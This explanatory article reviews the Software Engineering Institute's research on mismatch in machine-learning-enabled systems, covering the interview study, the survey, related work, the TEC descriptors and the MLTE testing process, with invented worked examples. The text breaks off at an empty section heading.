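# Mismatch in machine-learning-enabled systems: the research of Grace Lewis and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute

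## What is mismatch in a system that contains a machine-learning model?

Machine-learning (ML) mismatch is a type of failure in software that contains a machine-learning model, a program that learned its task from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model may work well for the people who trained it but badly inside a larger system, because one person made a false assumption about the model, its data or the computer it runs on, and another had the information to correct it. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have studied the problem under this name since 2019.

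### The institute and the researchers

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development center. According to its *About the SEI*, such centers are nonprofit public–private partnerships that do research for the US government, and the SEI is one of ten that the Department of Defense (DoD) sponsors. It dates from 1984. *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* (Ozkaya, 2021) reports that by 2021 it had 730 employees and about $145 million a year in funding. Carnegie Mellon University runs the SEI, and the university's *Renewed Mission* reports that the DoD has since renewed its contract for another five years.

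Grace Lewis was the principal investigator of the mismatch project, according to her 2021 biography for ICSE, a software engineering conference. She leads the SEI team that works on AI-enabled systems and on computing for teams in the field with few resources, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Grace A. Lewis* lists her as the society's president for 2026. Stephany Bellomo works on software architecture at the SEI and was earlier an engineer at companies including Lockheed Martin and Intuit, according to Cutter's *Stephany Bellomo*. Lewis, Bellomo and April Galyardt, also at the SEI, described the problem and a plan for studying it in *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (2019). Lewis and Bellomo wrote the study that followed, *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), with Ipek Ozkaya, technical director of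 the SEI's group for engineering intelligent software systems. The Department of Defense funded the work in both papers.

The SEI, a defence research centre, studies mismatch partly because the DoD depends on software that other people build and can be seriously harmed when a model fails in use. In the SEI's *Research Review 2021*, the entry for another of Lewis's projects warns that if nobody notices a deployed model getting worse, the results can include costly re-engineering, scrapped systems and misinformed decisions. There was also little existing guidance to use. In 2019 Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt thought that machine-learning development was still mostly research or stand-alone projects, except at large companies such as Google and Microsoft.

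### Three groups of people and one model

In their 2019 paper, Lewis and colleagues call a piece of software an ML-enabled system if at least one of its functions depends on an ML component. An ML component is a trained model wrapped as a software component so that it can work within the larger system. In the paper's basic diagram, an ordinary piece of software passes data to the ML component, which produces what they call an insight, such as a label or a prediction. Another ordinary piece of software then uses the insight.

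A data scientist develops the model for such a system, starting with raw data and an untrained model. The data scientist produces the training data by cleaning the raw data and doing "feature engineering", which means working out the quantities the model will learn from. Training then yields candidate models, and the data scientist repeats the process until some of them are good enough. The data scientist tries those on separate test data, keeps the one that does best on a chosen measure such as accuracy, and passes that trained model to the software engineer.

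The software engineer builds the model into the larger system and tests the result until it passes every test. The whole ML-enabled system then goes to operations staff, who deploy it in the production environment (the computers it will run on), operate it and monitor it. They also look after the databases and data feeds that supply its production data, the data the deployed model processes.

Data scientists, software engineers and operations staff want different things from the same model. In their slides for the 2019 paper, Lewis and colleagues say that data scientists work by exploration, mainly want results they can be highly confident in, and have at best "some notion" of the production data. Software engineers care about correct functions, speed, security and ease of maintenance. They know roughly what data to expect but may not ask the questions about it that a data scientist would.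 Operations staff are more alert to crashes and bugs than to a gradual statistical change in the input, and they lack the information to judge whether a given output is correct.

The hand-offs all run in one direction, from training towards use, but much of the necessary information would have to go the other way. For example, operations staff may be the only people who know how much memory the production computer has. The data scientist needs that figure before choosing a model, possibly months before operations staff hear about the model.

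### The 2021 definition

Lewis and colleagues define ML mismatch as a problem that occurs in developing, deploying or operating an ML-enabled system, results from stakeholders' incorrect assumptions about system elements, and has a negative consequence. They add that the problem can be traced to information that stakeholders could have shared to prevent it.

The *incorrect assumption* can be unconscious. An engineer who feeds camera pictures straight into a model has assumed that the model can take them as they are, even if nobody ever thought about it. The 2019 paper had described the same idea as a gap between what each group assumes about an element and what that element guarantees.

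A *system element* is whatever the assumption is about. The 2019 slides limit the term to non-human entities involved in training, integrating and operating the system, such as data, models, testing tools and computing environments. The model's task and purpose are also elements, so a data scientist who builds a good model for the wrong task has made an incorrect assumption about a system element.

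The same slides list delays from rework, incorrect results, poor performance and, at worst, mission failure as *negative consequences* of finding a mismatch late. A false belief that causes no harm is not a mismatch under this definition.

The *shareable information* makes mismatch a problem of communication and distinguishes it from the many other ways a model can fail. It is also the most debatable part of the definition. When Ozkaya restated the definition later in 2021, she wrote that the team "posit" that a mismatch can be traced to such information. The team also used this condition to decide which cases to include in the study, as described below.

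### An invented example

Suppose an army engineering unit wants a camera on a truck to flag damaged stretches of road. This example and its numbers are invented, but the kinds of mismatch come from the 2019 paper.

A data scientist trains several image classifiers on a large server with powerful graphics processors. The best one labels 94% of the test pictures correctly. A much smaller one labels 91% correctly, but the data scientist drops it because the task description doesn't mention speed or hardware. The truck carries a small computer with no graphics processor, on which the 94% model takes six seconds per picture. The camera takes a picture every two seconds, so after an hour 1,200 of the 1,800 pictures are still waiting to be labelled. The smaller model would have kept up. This is a mismatch in **computing resources**, and it happened because nobody told the data scientist the specification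 of the truck's computer, which operations staff had known all along.

The **input format** can cause problems independently of the hardware. Before training, the data scientist's script shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and stored its colours in the order red, green, blue. The truck's camera produces larger pictures with the colours in the order blue, green, red. The software engineer receives the model without the script. The difference in size immediately stops the program with an error, so the engineer writes some conversion code. (The 2019 paper describes large amounts of such "glue code" as a typical result when a model's inputs and outputs do not fit the production data.) The difference in colour order causes no error, because the numbers still have the right shape. The model returns a label even though it receives red clay as blue. No test pictures with known labels came with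 the model, so the engineer's tests check only that it returns some label, and they pass.

Now suppose the team repairs both faults and the system goes into service in summer. Operations staff **monitor** whether it is running, how much memory it uses and how often it crashes, as they would for any program. In November snow covers the roads. The training pictures contained no snow, so accuracy falls to 70%, but every indicator on the screen stays normal. The data scientist, who had judged the model by its accuracy from the start, could have told operations staff to have someone check a sample of labels every week, but nobody told them. The system also does not keep the pictures that such a check would need. Arguably there is a further mismatch in the data, because the unit knew that it drives in winter and the data scientist did not.

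Fixing one of these faults would not fix the others. A faster computer on the truck, for example, would have produced labels sooner, but they would still have been wrong. No one did especially badly by the standards of their own job. The data scientist picked the most accurate model, the engineer's tests passed, and the operators kept the system running.

### What does not count

The 2021 study used two criteria to distinguish mismatches from other problems in machine-learning projects. The researchers divided interviews with practitioners into segments and counted a segment only if it described a stakeholder making an incorrect assumption about a system element, and if sharing information would have prevented the situation. The colour problem on the truck would meet both criteria. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the first criterion with a software engineer who assumes that a model can process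 production data as it stands, and the second with a data science team that should have supplied its data-preparation code along with the model.

A segment also had to meet none of five exclusion criteria. Three exclude problems within one group's own process: a data scientist chose the wrong model parameters, software engineers were using different versions of Python from one another, or the operations team's monitoring tool had no good way of alerting users. Another excludes problems that no exchange of information could solve, such as a data science team not having enough data to train the model properly. The last excludes talk unrelated to a mismatch, such as introductions and small talk.

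Under these rules, whether a fault in the truck's system counts as a mismatch depends on who knew what, so two systems with the same technical fault can be classified differently. If operations staff know that they should track accuracy but their tool cannot raise an alarm, the fault is internal to operations and does not count. It does count if nobody ever told them about accuracy. Poor performance in winter is excluded if no pictures of snowy roads exist anywhere, because the cause is a lack of data. But if the unit has ten thousand such pictures on a disk and the data scientist never heard about them, the same poor performance is a mismatch.

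This is a reasonable way to isolate a problem that better documentation might fix, but it limits what the results can show. The researchers counted a case only if sharing information could have prevented it, so the results are not evidence that mismatches are preventable in that way. The totals also do not show what share of all failed machine-learning projects comes from poor communication. Neither inclusion criterion mentions a negative consequence, although the definition requires one. The interviewers did ask for consequences along with each example.

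### Why the public sector might have it worse

Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt presented the 2019 paper at a symposium on AI in government. They were particularly worried about mismatch in the public sector because they expected the three groups to belong to three different organisations there, whereas in a company the groups may share an employer.

In that setting, one contractor trains the model, another builds it into the truck's software, and the army runs it. Even the data scientist's simplest question, what computer the model will run on, has to cross two organisational boundaries, and perhaps nobody has to answer it unless a contract requires it. Lewis and her colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they suggested that their planned descriptors, structured records of each system element, would give government program offices examples of information to request from suppliers or requirements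 to impose on them.

Some later observations fit the expectation. In the 2021 study, having to rewrite a model in another programming language seemed to be common among interviewees who got their models from outside contractors, most of whom were from government. Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, describes defence testing as split between the contractor, who tests the model before delivery, and separate government organisations that test the system afterwards. Model developers may lack requirements, knowledge of the surrounding system and representative test data, while the engineers who receive the model may have no data to test it with and not know how to test it. When a late test fails because of the model, the delays compound. These observations don't compare government systems with commercial ones, and neither the 2019 paper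 nor the 2021 study measured whether government systems have more mismatch.

The 2019 paper's other reason, which also applies to companies, is that system elements change independently of one another and "at a different rhythm". The contractor might retrain the road model once a year, the camera's manufacturer might update the camera's software overnight, and the roads change with the weather. An assumption that was correct at delivery can therefore become incorrect without anyone making a new mistake. With three organisations involved, the one that makes a change may not know who relies on the old arrangement.

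## Which mismatches did practitioners report, and how strong is the evidence?

Lewis and colleagues collected real cases of mismatch from practitioners. They held 20 one-hour interviews between November 2019 and July 2020, then ran a survey that drew 31 responses. They reported both in a 2021 paper.

### From interviews to categories

The researchers already knew all 20 interviewees from current or earlier work. They wanted people who had developed or deployed a model inside a working system, so they excluded those with only academic experience and those whose models ran alone to produce reports. Each interviewee received slides about the project beforehand, including examples of system elements. The interviewer then followed a script that included asking what information would have prevented each mismatch.

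One researcher divided each conversation into segments, starting a new one at each new example. Two researchers independently applied the inclusion and exclusion criteria to each segment. A third reviewed the segments on which they disagreed and discussed them with the pair until they reached a consensus. The paper does not report how often the pair disagreed.

Two researchers then sorted the accepted mismatches by which system element the missing information was about, assigning up to three elements to each mismatch. For example, if a data scientist knew neither the memory of the production computer nor the required response time, that would count as one mismatch but two pieces of missing information. After three rounds of sorting, the team had 140 mismatches and 232 pieces of missing information, in seven categories and 34 subcategories.

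The initial categories came from the slides that the interviewees had seen. The researchers added categories as they worked, but the slides may have influenced both which examples the interviewees thought of and how the researchers sorted them.

| What the missing information was about | Share of the 232 pieces | Most common subcategory, with its share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data (17%), tied with specifications and interfaces (17%) |
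| Production environment | 16% | Runtime metrics, logs and user feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | Metadata, such as the time and place of collection (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages, frameworks and libraries (45%) |
| Production data | 8% | Statistics describing the data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | The steps that turn raw data into training data (62%) |

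The middle column shows shares of the 232 pieces of information, so the trained model's 36% is not its share of mismatches or of failed projects. The order of the categories depends partly on where the team drew the boundaries. The trained model has nine subcategories and the production environment only three, yet the largest subcategory in the study, runtime metrics, belongs to the production environment, with 20 examples. Problems with programming languages and tools would total 19 if counted together, but the team split them between the trained model (10) and the development environment (9).

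### What the interviewees described

One software engineer could not get the data scientists to say what components existed, how they were specified, or "what would be some reasonable test we could run against them". Other engineers received test data but found it inadequate. It came with exact expected answers, but testing a model requires a range of acceptable ones. It also contained no faulty or unfamiliar inputs.

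For the production environment, a data scientist described being asked to investigate a bad prediction by a model in use. The data scientist could not reproduce the prediction without the same input data in the development environment. For the development environment, a software engineer who was moving models out of the programming language R eventually traced some strange failures to a difference in how R and Python handle decimal numbers.

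One of the examples under task and purpose may not fit the study's definition of a mismatch. A data scientist said that a typical assignment amounted to "hey, we have a lot of data. Go do some data science", which left the data scientist largely responsible for defining the problem. This is a mismatch if somebody in the client's organisation knew what the model was for and failed to say so. However, it is unclear from the quotation whether anybody had decided what the model was for. If nobody had, there was no information to share, and the case would be excluded under the study's rules.

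### The survey

In the survey, the team asked how important it was to share each of the 34 kinds of information to prevent mismatch. They sent it only to the interviewees and asked them to pass it on to colleagues with suitable experience. Fifteen of the 31 responses came from the interviewees. Sixteen respondents were data scientists, 10 were software engineers, and five were operations staff and managers, whom the researchers combined into one group.

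Respondents rated nearly everything as important or very important, but people in different roles wanted to know different things about a trained model. All 16 data scientists gave its evaluation results one of these top two ratings, compared with eight of the 10 software engineers. Data scientists need those results as a baseline for judging later whether the model has got worse. All 10 engineers gave top ratings to test cases, the model's assumptions and limitations, and guidance on interpreting its output. All five people in the mixed group gave top ratings to the hardware and software the model needs to run, but only 12 of the data scientists and seven of the engineers did. Lewis and colleagues take this as a hint that data scientists often do not treat the production environment as a constraint, which would fit the interviewees' accounts of models too complex to run there.

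The survey and the interviews disagree in several places. Runtime metrics had the most interview examples but also received more "not important" ratings in the survey than anything else about the production environment. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of operations staff among the respondents. Their figures offer little support for that explanation, because 13 of the 16 data scientists and nine of the 10 engineers rated runtime metrics as important or very important, compared with only three of the five people in the group that included operations. The managers in that group may have lowered the figure, but five people are too few to tell. The disagreement is mild, since 25 of the 31 respondents rated runtime metrics as important or very important.

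Information about the version of the training data ranked last. Only 19 of the 31 respondents rated it important or very important, and it accounted for about two of the 232 pieces of missing information. This surprised the researchers, because anyone repairing or retraining a model would seem to need to know exactly which data it was trained on.

All 31 respondents considered information about the format and meaning of production data important, yet the interviews produced only three examples of a mismatch about it. The researchers suggest that teams often take their raw data from the production data and so already know it well. If they are right, a high importance rating does not mean that mismatches are frequent, since a team may always share certain information because it considers it vital.

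### How far to trust the numbers

Lewis and colleagues seem to overstate the evidence when they say that the high ratings demonstrate the validity of the causes they identified. Respondents did not have to weigh the value of the information against the time needed to write it down, and few engineers would call sharing information about a system unimportant. Almost half of the respondents had also supplied the original examples, and the others heard of the survey through those who had.

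The researchers acknowledge that their sample may not represent practitioners in general, that they may have missed some types of mismatch, and that the large number of data scientists may have biased the results. To reduce this bias, they asked interviewees about information they had failed to provide as well as information they had not received. They also proposed repeating the study with a larger, better balanced group.

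The researchers had difficulty finding operations staff to interview. They asked interviewees to suggest people in all three roles, but most could not identify an operations person on their team. Lewis and colleagues conjecture that projects do not regard operations staff as key stakeholders. That may be true, but the lack of operations interviewees also means that the study has little first-hand evidence from the people who run these systems.

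The study classifies mismatches, but because of its selection criteria it cannot be used to estimate what share of failures they cause, and a larger sample would not change that. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their results demonstrate that better communication and automated detection can improve the engineering of ML-enabled systems. Nobody had tried either remedy in this phase. The evidence that sharing information would have helped is the judgement of the interviewees, looking back, and of the researchers who read the transcripts.

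The classification is still useful. A team starting a project could go through the 34 subcategories and ask who has the information for each, which would help whether the trained model's true share of mismatches is 36% or 20%.

### Problems that information alone would not solve

Lewis then took part in a study that covered more than missing information, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about the points where data scientists and software engineers have to work together. They looked for a variety of roles, countries and types of company, mostly outside the largest technology firms, and where possible interviewed several people from the same organisation separately. They also compared the interviews with 61 papers and sent a draft to the interviewees, ten of whom replied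 and generally agreed with it. The sample still leaned towards machine learning, with 23 people in roles focused on it and only two in operations. It included no clients, and developers on government projects declined more often than others.

Much of what the interviewees described resembles the 2021 findings. At one organisation, the product team and the model team had different assumptions about the model's inputs, and discovered this only late, after a lot of back and forth. Requirements for models rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Three interviewees mentioned requirements for response time, and one mentioned a memory limit. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (data on how the running system behaves), which is consistent with the many complaints about runtime metrics in the earlier interviews.

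But some of the problems would have remained even if people had shared more information. One interviewee's team asked the company's data warehouse team for data, and the warehouse team refused because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. It apparently understood the request but had other priorities. Nahar and colleagues describe this as a lack of negotiating power, and they found it in many model teams that depended on other people's data. Another interviewee received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows to build a model from.

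The division of responsibilities also caused problems. Model teams often thought their job ended once they had evaluated a model for accuracy and delivered it. In several organisations the product team did not plan to test the complete system either, so nobody tested it properly. Some data scientists also worked separately from their colleagues until it was time to integrate the model, even when they were all on the same small team.

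The most serious difficulty for the idea of mismatch is that some of the necessary information may not exist at the start. Thirteen of the 28 organisations built the model first and then decided what the product should do based on what the model could do. Nineteen interviewees said the uncertainty of machine learning made it hard to estimate development time. In such a project, a data scientist who asks on the first day how accurate the model must be may get no useful answer, because nobody can know what is achievable before running some experiments. Even if the teams shared everything they knew at the start, they would have to keep talking as they learned more.

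Vocabulary is a more ambiguous case. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, whereas many software engineers associate it with response time, so two people can discuss the same requirement and understand it differently. An agreed list of terms would probably prevent this misunderstanding, so it arguably still counts as mismatch.

### The synthesis of 50 papers

Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), again including Lewis, reviewed the wider literature in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*. They selected 50 papers from 2010 to 2022 whose researchers had interviewed or surveyed practitioners, extracted 520 passages about challenges, grouped them and counted how many papers reported each challenge. The subtitle's figure of more than 4,758 practitioners is the sum of 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses in 43 of the papers. The other seven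 gave no count, and some people may have taken part in more than one study.

Several of the common challenges resemble the 2021 categories. Nineteen papers reported that models are difficult to test and debug because they lack specifications, and 17 reported that vague problem descriptions made it hard to connect business goals with measures of a model's quality. Nine described problems with documentation. Seven reported difficulty tracking data versions, the item that the 2021 respondents had rated lowest. The synthesis also covers causes that better communication alone would not remove. Twelve papers reported teams without the necessary range of skills, 10 reported internal security and privacy policies that restricted access to data, and six reported limits on money and computing resources.

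The 50 papers include both the mismatch study and the 2022 interviews, so this is not independent confirmation of the mismatch study. Both are among the nine papers on documentation and the seven that report differences between training data and production data. The counts also depend on what researchers chose to ask about, and a challenge that appears in many papers is not necessarily common or severe. Nahar and colleagues add that they could not look for conflicts between studies, because papers typically report only the challenges that practitioners have.

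### Studies by other groups

Other researchers have found similar problems, although none of the studies below repeated the 2021 method or used its categories. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) presents an international survey in which practitioners described their problems in their own words. According to the paper, the answers validate and extend existing findings.

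Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, analysed 66 hours of recorded talks and conversations from a large online community of practitioners. Despite the 2026 date, the work is from 2023, and the recordings run from April 2020 to May 2022. The study is useful here because most of the speakers held leading positions, whereas the 2022 interviews included few managers. In what looks like a clear case of mismatch, one speaker described a product that worked well on its training data but went wrong in use. The developer later found out by chance that the training data had been only one stream of the data the system needed.

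Mailach and Siegmund attribute most of their 17 "anti-patterns", or recurring bad practices, to organisation and management. For example, a team may refuse to supply data because doing so costs it money and brings it no benefit, or a company may hire statisticians when it needs engineers to maintain its data pipelines. The speakers in the videos they studied thought that tools could relieve the symptoms, but that the causes too often lay within the organisation. The choice of videos probably encouraged this conclusion, because in the first round Mailach and Siegmund kept only those in which someone said the word "team" and then discussed such problems. Lewis and colleagues likewise found the missing information they had selected for, so neither study can show which kind of cause matters more.

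In a newer study, *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners at a single semiconductor company. They identified 16 challenges, of which unclear roles and duties came up most often. Seven participants mentioned fragmented communication early in a project, and four mentioned insufficient documentation. One of these four worked with a large shared database that represented types of measurement as numbers, without clear documentation of what the numbers meant. Interviewees in the 2021 study had the same complaint, and missing explanations of data fields made up 31% of that study's raw-data category.

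Perhaps the best anecdote in favour of sharing information comes from the same company. A process engineer recalled a project in which neither side understood what the other needed or could deliver. After the two sides talked directly, integration work that someone had estimated at 100 hours took about two. This is one person's recollection, and the original estimate may have been too high, but the mismatch researchers hope for savings of this kind.

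Other participants had shared the information and still had problems. Two said that people ignored existing documentation, and one of them explained that the outside teams integrating the software rarely consulted it. Better documentation may not help if the people who need it don't read it. A data scientist spent a significant part of the working week explaining the same basic principles of machine learning to different stakeholders. Azamnouri and colleagues conclude that tools alone will not easily close such gaps, because people have to keep negotiating their goals and responsibilities. All twelve participants worked at one company, so the study can't show how common these problems are elsewhere, and none of them had an operations job.

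## How can the missing information be written down and checked?

Lewis and colleagues designed their descriptors so that teams could record often-missing information in a form that a program could check. Each descriptor lists the attributes of one system element, such as how much memory the model needs or how much the production computer has. A program can compare the values that different people enter and warn the team about conflicts before anyone builds on a wrong assumption.

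### From anecdotes to conditions

In 2019, Lewis and colleagues planned to interview practitioners about mismatches they had encountered. At the same time, they would collect the attributes that people already used to describe models and data in academic papers, practitioners' own writing and GitHub project descriptions. They would then combine the results in a spreadsheet with a row for each mismatch and a column for each attribute. In each row, they would mark the attributes that could reveal the mismatch and write the mismatch as a condition on those attributes. In their sample row, a mismatch occurs when attribute 1 plus attribute 2 is greater than attribute 5.

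The researchers would next look for empty rows and columns. An empty row would mean that nobody was documenting the information needed to detect that mismatch, so they would add an attribute. An empty column might point to a mismatch that no interviewee had mentioned. For each attribute, they would also decide who could supply the value, whether it was reasonable to ask for it, how to confirm it, and whether a script could use it.

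The team planned to have the practitioners review the mapping and the judgements about feasibility, and hoped for 90% agreement on each. It also planned to write scripts to detect two or three mismatches in one real project. In 2021 Lewis and colleagues still listed validation in industry as a next step. A later SEI blog post, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, reports that the team had finished the mapping and would give the details in another post. It describes an automated detection tool as future work. No results seem to have been published for either the review or the scripts. Neither the blog post nor Lewis's 2024 slides on the finished descriptors give an agreement figure or name a project in which scripts found a mismatch.

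### Two checks with invented numbers

Suppose a model needs 6 GB of memory, the data pipeline (the code that prepares the model's input) needs another 3 GB, and the production computer has 8 GB. A program checking the condition from the sample row would report a mismatch, because 6 + 3 is greater than 8. A data scientist who looked only at the model would have found nothing wrong, because each part fits on the computer by itself.

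The check depends on what people mean by the numbers. If the pipeline needed 2 GB, the total would be exactly 8 GB and the check would give no warning, even though the operating system also needs some memory. Somebody has to decide whether the field for the computer's memory means installed memory or free memory.

The other check runs while the system is in use. In 2021 Lewis and colleagues proposed a detector that takes the distribution of the training data from its descriptor and compares it with production data using a chi-square test. Suppose the navigation system on the road-inspection truck tags every picture with one of three road types. Half of the training pictures show main roads, 30% town streets and 20% dirt tracks. The team compares those shares with 1,000 pictures from the truck:

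| Road type | Expected from training shares | Observed | (Observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 500 | 400 | 20.0 |
| Town street | 300 | 350 | 8.3 |
| Dirt track | 200 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40.8 |

If the truck's pictures followed the training shares, the total would exceed 5.99 by chance only about 5% of the time. The total is 40.8, so the detector raises an alarm.

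The result depends heavily on the number of pictures. With 100 pictures in the same proportions as before (40, 35 and 25), the total would be only 4.1, too low to set off the alarm. With 100,000 pictures, shares of 50.5%, 29.8% and 19.7% would give a total of 10.8 and set it off, although such a small change would rarely matter. The team still has to choose the sample size and decide how large a shift matters, and the alarm alone does not show whether the model has become less accurate.

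### What the SEI released

The researchers had planned to write the descriptors in XML but switched to JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which fields a data file must contain and what type of value each can hold. The SEI published the descriptors with TEC, an open-source tool for filling them in and detecting mismatch. SEI's *TEC* lists eight descriptors, one more than the number of categories in the interview study. The last column of this table follows the division of work that the blog post suggests.

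| Descriptor | What it records | Interview category | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| System context | Business goals, task, success criteria, use, risks | Task and purpose | Project or product team |
| Raw data | Sources of the training data | Raw data | Data owners |
| Data pipeline | Code that prepares data for the model | None of its own | Not stated |
| Training data | Data used to train the model | Training data | Data scientists |
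| Trained model | The model to be deployed | Trained model | Data scientists |
| Development environment | Where engineers test and integrate the ML component | Development environment | Software engineers |
| Production environment | Where the ML component runs | Production environment | Operations staff |
| Production data | Data the deployed component processes | Production data | Operations staff |

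The main addition is a descriptor for the data pipeline. In the interview study, the researchers had classed problems with the pipeline code under training data if they were in the original preparation steps, and under production data if they were in the deployed version. A separate descriptor makes sense because a difference between the two versions can cause faults like the truck's reversed colours.

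Lewis describes TEC as a tool for "input, sharing and detection". A team installs it on its own computer or server and opens it as a web page. The project's introductory page explains the installation and the eight descriptors, but not which mismatches TEC detects or what rules it applies. People must supply the values. A schema can ensure that the memory field contains a number, but not that the number is correct. Many fields also need human judgement, because no formula can compare a paragraph about business goals with a model. For those fields, a descriptor works more like a checklist, which the researchers always intended as one of its uses.

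There is little evidence that anyone outside the SEI uses TEC. Its GitHub page shows 41 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and lists no users. The 2021 paper had described a future community that would extend the descriptors and build tools around them.

### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Other researchers had already proposed standard documents for machine learning. Datasheets for datasets are answers to a set of questions about why and how the data was collected. Model cards are short reports on a model's intended use and measured performance. In FactSheets, proposed at IBM, the supplier of an AI service declares how the service was built and tested.

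In 2021, Lewis and colleagues criticized these formats for leaving out the concerns of software engineers and operations staff, for not being machine-readable, and for helping people choose or evaluate an existing dataset or model but not develop a whole system. In *MLTEing Models*, a 2023 paper on the testing process described below, Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues added that such documents describe models and datasets but not the requirements they have to meet.

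The complaint about machine-readability is now much weaker. Model cards on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can now begin with a block of structured data, and the industry group MLCommons has a machine-readable format for describing datasets, called Croissant. Changing the format does not answer the other two criticisms. A program could read a model's memory requirement from a model card, but it could not compare that figure with the production computer's memory unless operations staff had recorded that too. The main argument for descriptors is now that they cover the whole system. This advantage is untested, since the team's papers do not compare projects that used descriptors with projects that used model cards.

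### Who keeps a descriptor accurate?

A descriptor becomes wrong as soon as someone changes a system element without updating the descriptor. The 2019 plan covered who would supply each value and how to confirm it, but not who would revise it later. This is a serious omission, because Lewis and her colleagues warned in the same paper that system elements change independently.

A study of a different kind of software suggests how common the problem could become. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to give AI applications access to tools. Each tool comes with a written description, and mismatches between descriptions and code were widespread. Some tools had side effects that their developers had not declared. In most cases the same developers presumably wrote both the code and the description.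 The SEI's descriptors need contributions from several groups, possibly in different organisations, so keeping them accurate could be even harder.

Automation would help with some fields. For example, a script could record every night how much memory the production computer has, so nobody would have to remember to update that field. Someone would still have to be responsible for the business goals and assumptions.

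An organization that buys a model as a service may be unable to complete some of the descriptors. It can describe the system's context, the development environment, the production data and its own part of the data pipeline. The trained-model descriptor could include the interface, the version name, the supplier's published limitations and the buyer's own test results. But if the supplier does not disclose its training data, the descriptors for raw data and training data stay mostly empty, and the buyer has no training data to compare with the production data in the chi-square check above. The buyer could use an early sample of production data as a baseline, which would reveal later changes but not whether the model suited the data in the first place. For the production environment, the buyer may know the response time and usage limits, but not the hardware.

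In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) quote a practitioner who could never rule out that the data used to test a large language model had also been used to train it, because the supplier did not disclose the training data. Lewis and colleagues still argue that a pre-trained model must meet the requirements of the surrounding system, and that testing it against those requirements is especially important. A buyer can run such tests without knowing how the supplier built the model.

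### MLTE, from negotiation to report

Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is a process, with a supporting Python package, for agreeing on such requirements and testing a model against them. It began outside the mismatch project. In *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, Dotterrer recalls starting it with classmates and colleagues while studying at Carnegie Mellon and then working at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Lewis co-authored the 2023 paper with them, and an SEI team now develops the software.

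According to MLTE's documentation, a model's developers and the people who need the model start by negotiating. They discuss the deployment environment, the available data and the requirements, and record their agreements on a "Negotiation Card". The developers then train a model and compare it with an agreed baseline, a stage called initial model testing. If the model falls short, they check whether anything on the card should change, retrain the model and test again.

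Once the model beats the baseline, the group negotiates again, this time about everything the larger system needs from the model. The developers turn each requirement into a test case, which specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as a pass. They can copy code from a shared catalogue of earlier tests. In the 2023 version, Maffey and colleagues separated the function that takes a measurement from the one that checks the result. One function might measure a model's memory use at 430 MB, and another would check that figure against a limit of 512 MB. MLTE stores the results as evidence and compiles them into a report. If the stakeholders are not satisfied, they negotiate again, and may conclude that a requirement was unrealistic.

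This repeated negotiation partly answers the objection that some information does not exist at the start of a project, because the group can revise its requirements after seeing the first results. It still depends on the necessary people attending the meetings and having the authority to make agreements.

### One requirement worked through

MLTE makes vague requirements testable by using quality-attribute scenarios, a technique from software architecture. A quality attribute is a measurable property of a system other than its functions, such as response time or security. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the six parts of a scenario and illustrates them with an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden.

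The garden lends visitors small, cheap devices, and the model has to run on them. "It must work on our devices" would be too vague to test. As a scenario, the requirement might look like this:

| Part | In the garden |
|---|---|
| Source of the stimulus | A visitor with a borrowed device |
| Stimulus | A picture of a flower |
| Environment | Normal operation |
| Artifact (the thing under test) | The model |
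| Response | It runs without errors caused by a lack of resources |
| Response measure | At most 30% of the processor, 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space |

The developer can now write the test, using the pictures set aside during training because the requirement concerns resources, not unusual flowers. The developer runs the model on one of the garden's devices, measures processor and memory use with standard system commands, and adds up the sizes of the model's files. The model passes if all three figures are within their limits. The discussion may be as useful as the test, because the data scientist learns of the 512 MB limit while there is still time to choose a smaller model.

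Another garden scenario requires the model to identify blurry pictures as often as sharp ones. The developers test this by checking for a statistically significant difference between the two. But a model could apparently pass only because the developers tested too few pictures to reveal a real difference. It would be safer to agree on the largest acceptable drop in accuracy and test whether the model stays within it.

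### Does MLTE use the descriptors?

The SEI had planned to extend the descriptors to support testing and to build a testing assistant based on them. When it announced the release of MLTE in October 2024, it stated that MLTE "incorporates TEC" (SEI, 2024). This is the clearest link between the two, but the 2023 and 2024 technical papers on MLTE mention neither TEC nor the eight descriptors, although they cite the mismatch study as part of their motivation. The Negotiation Card covers some of the same information as the descriptors, which may be what the SEI meant.

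### The evidence for MLTE

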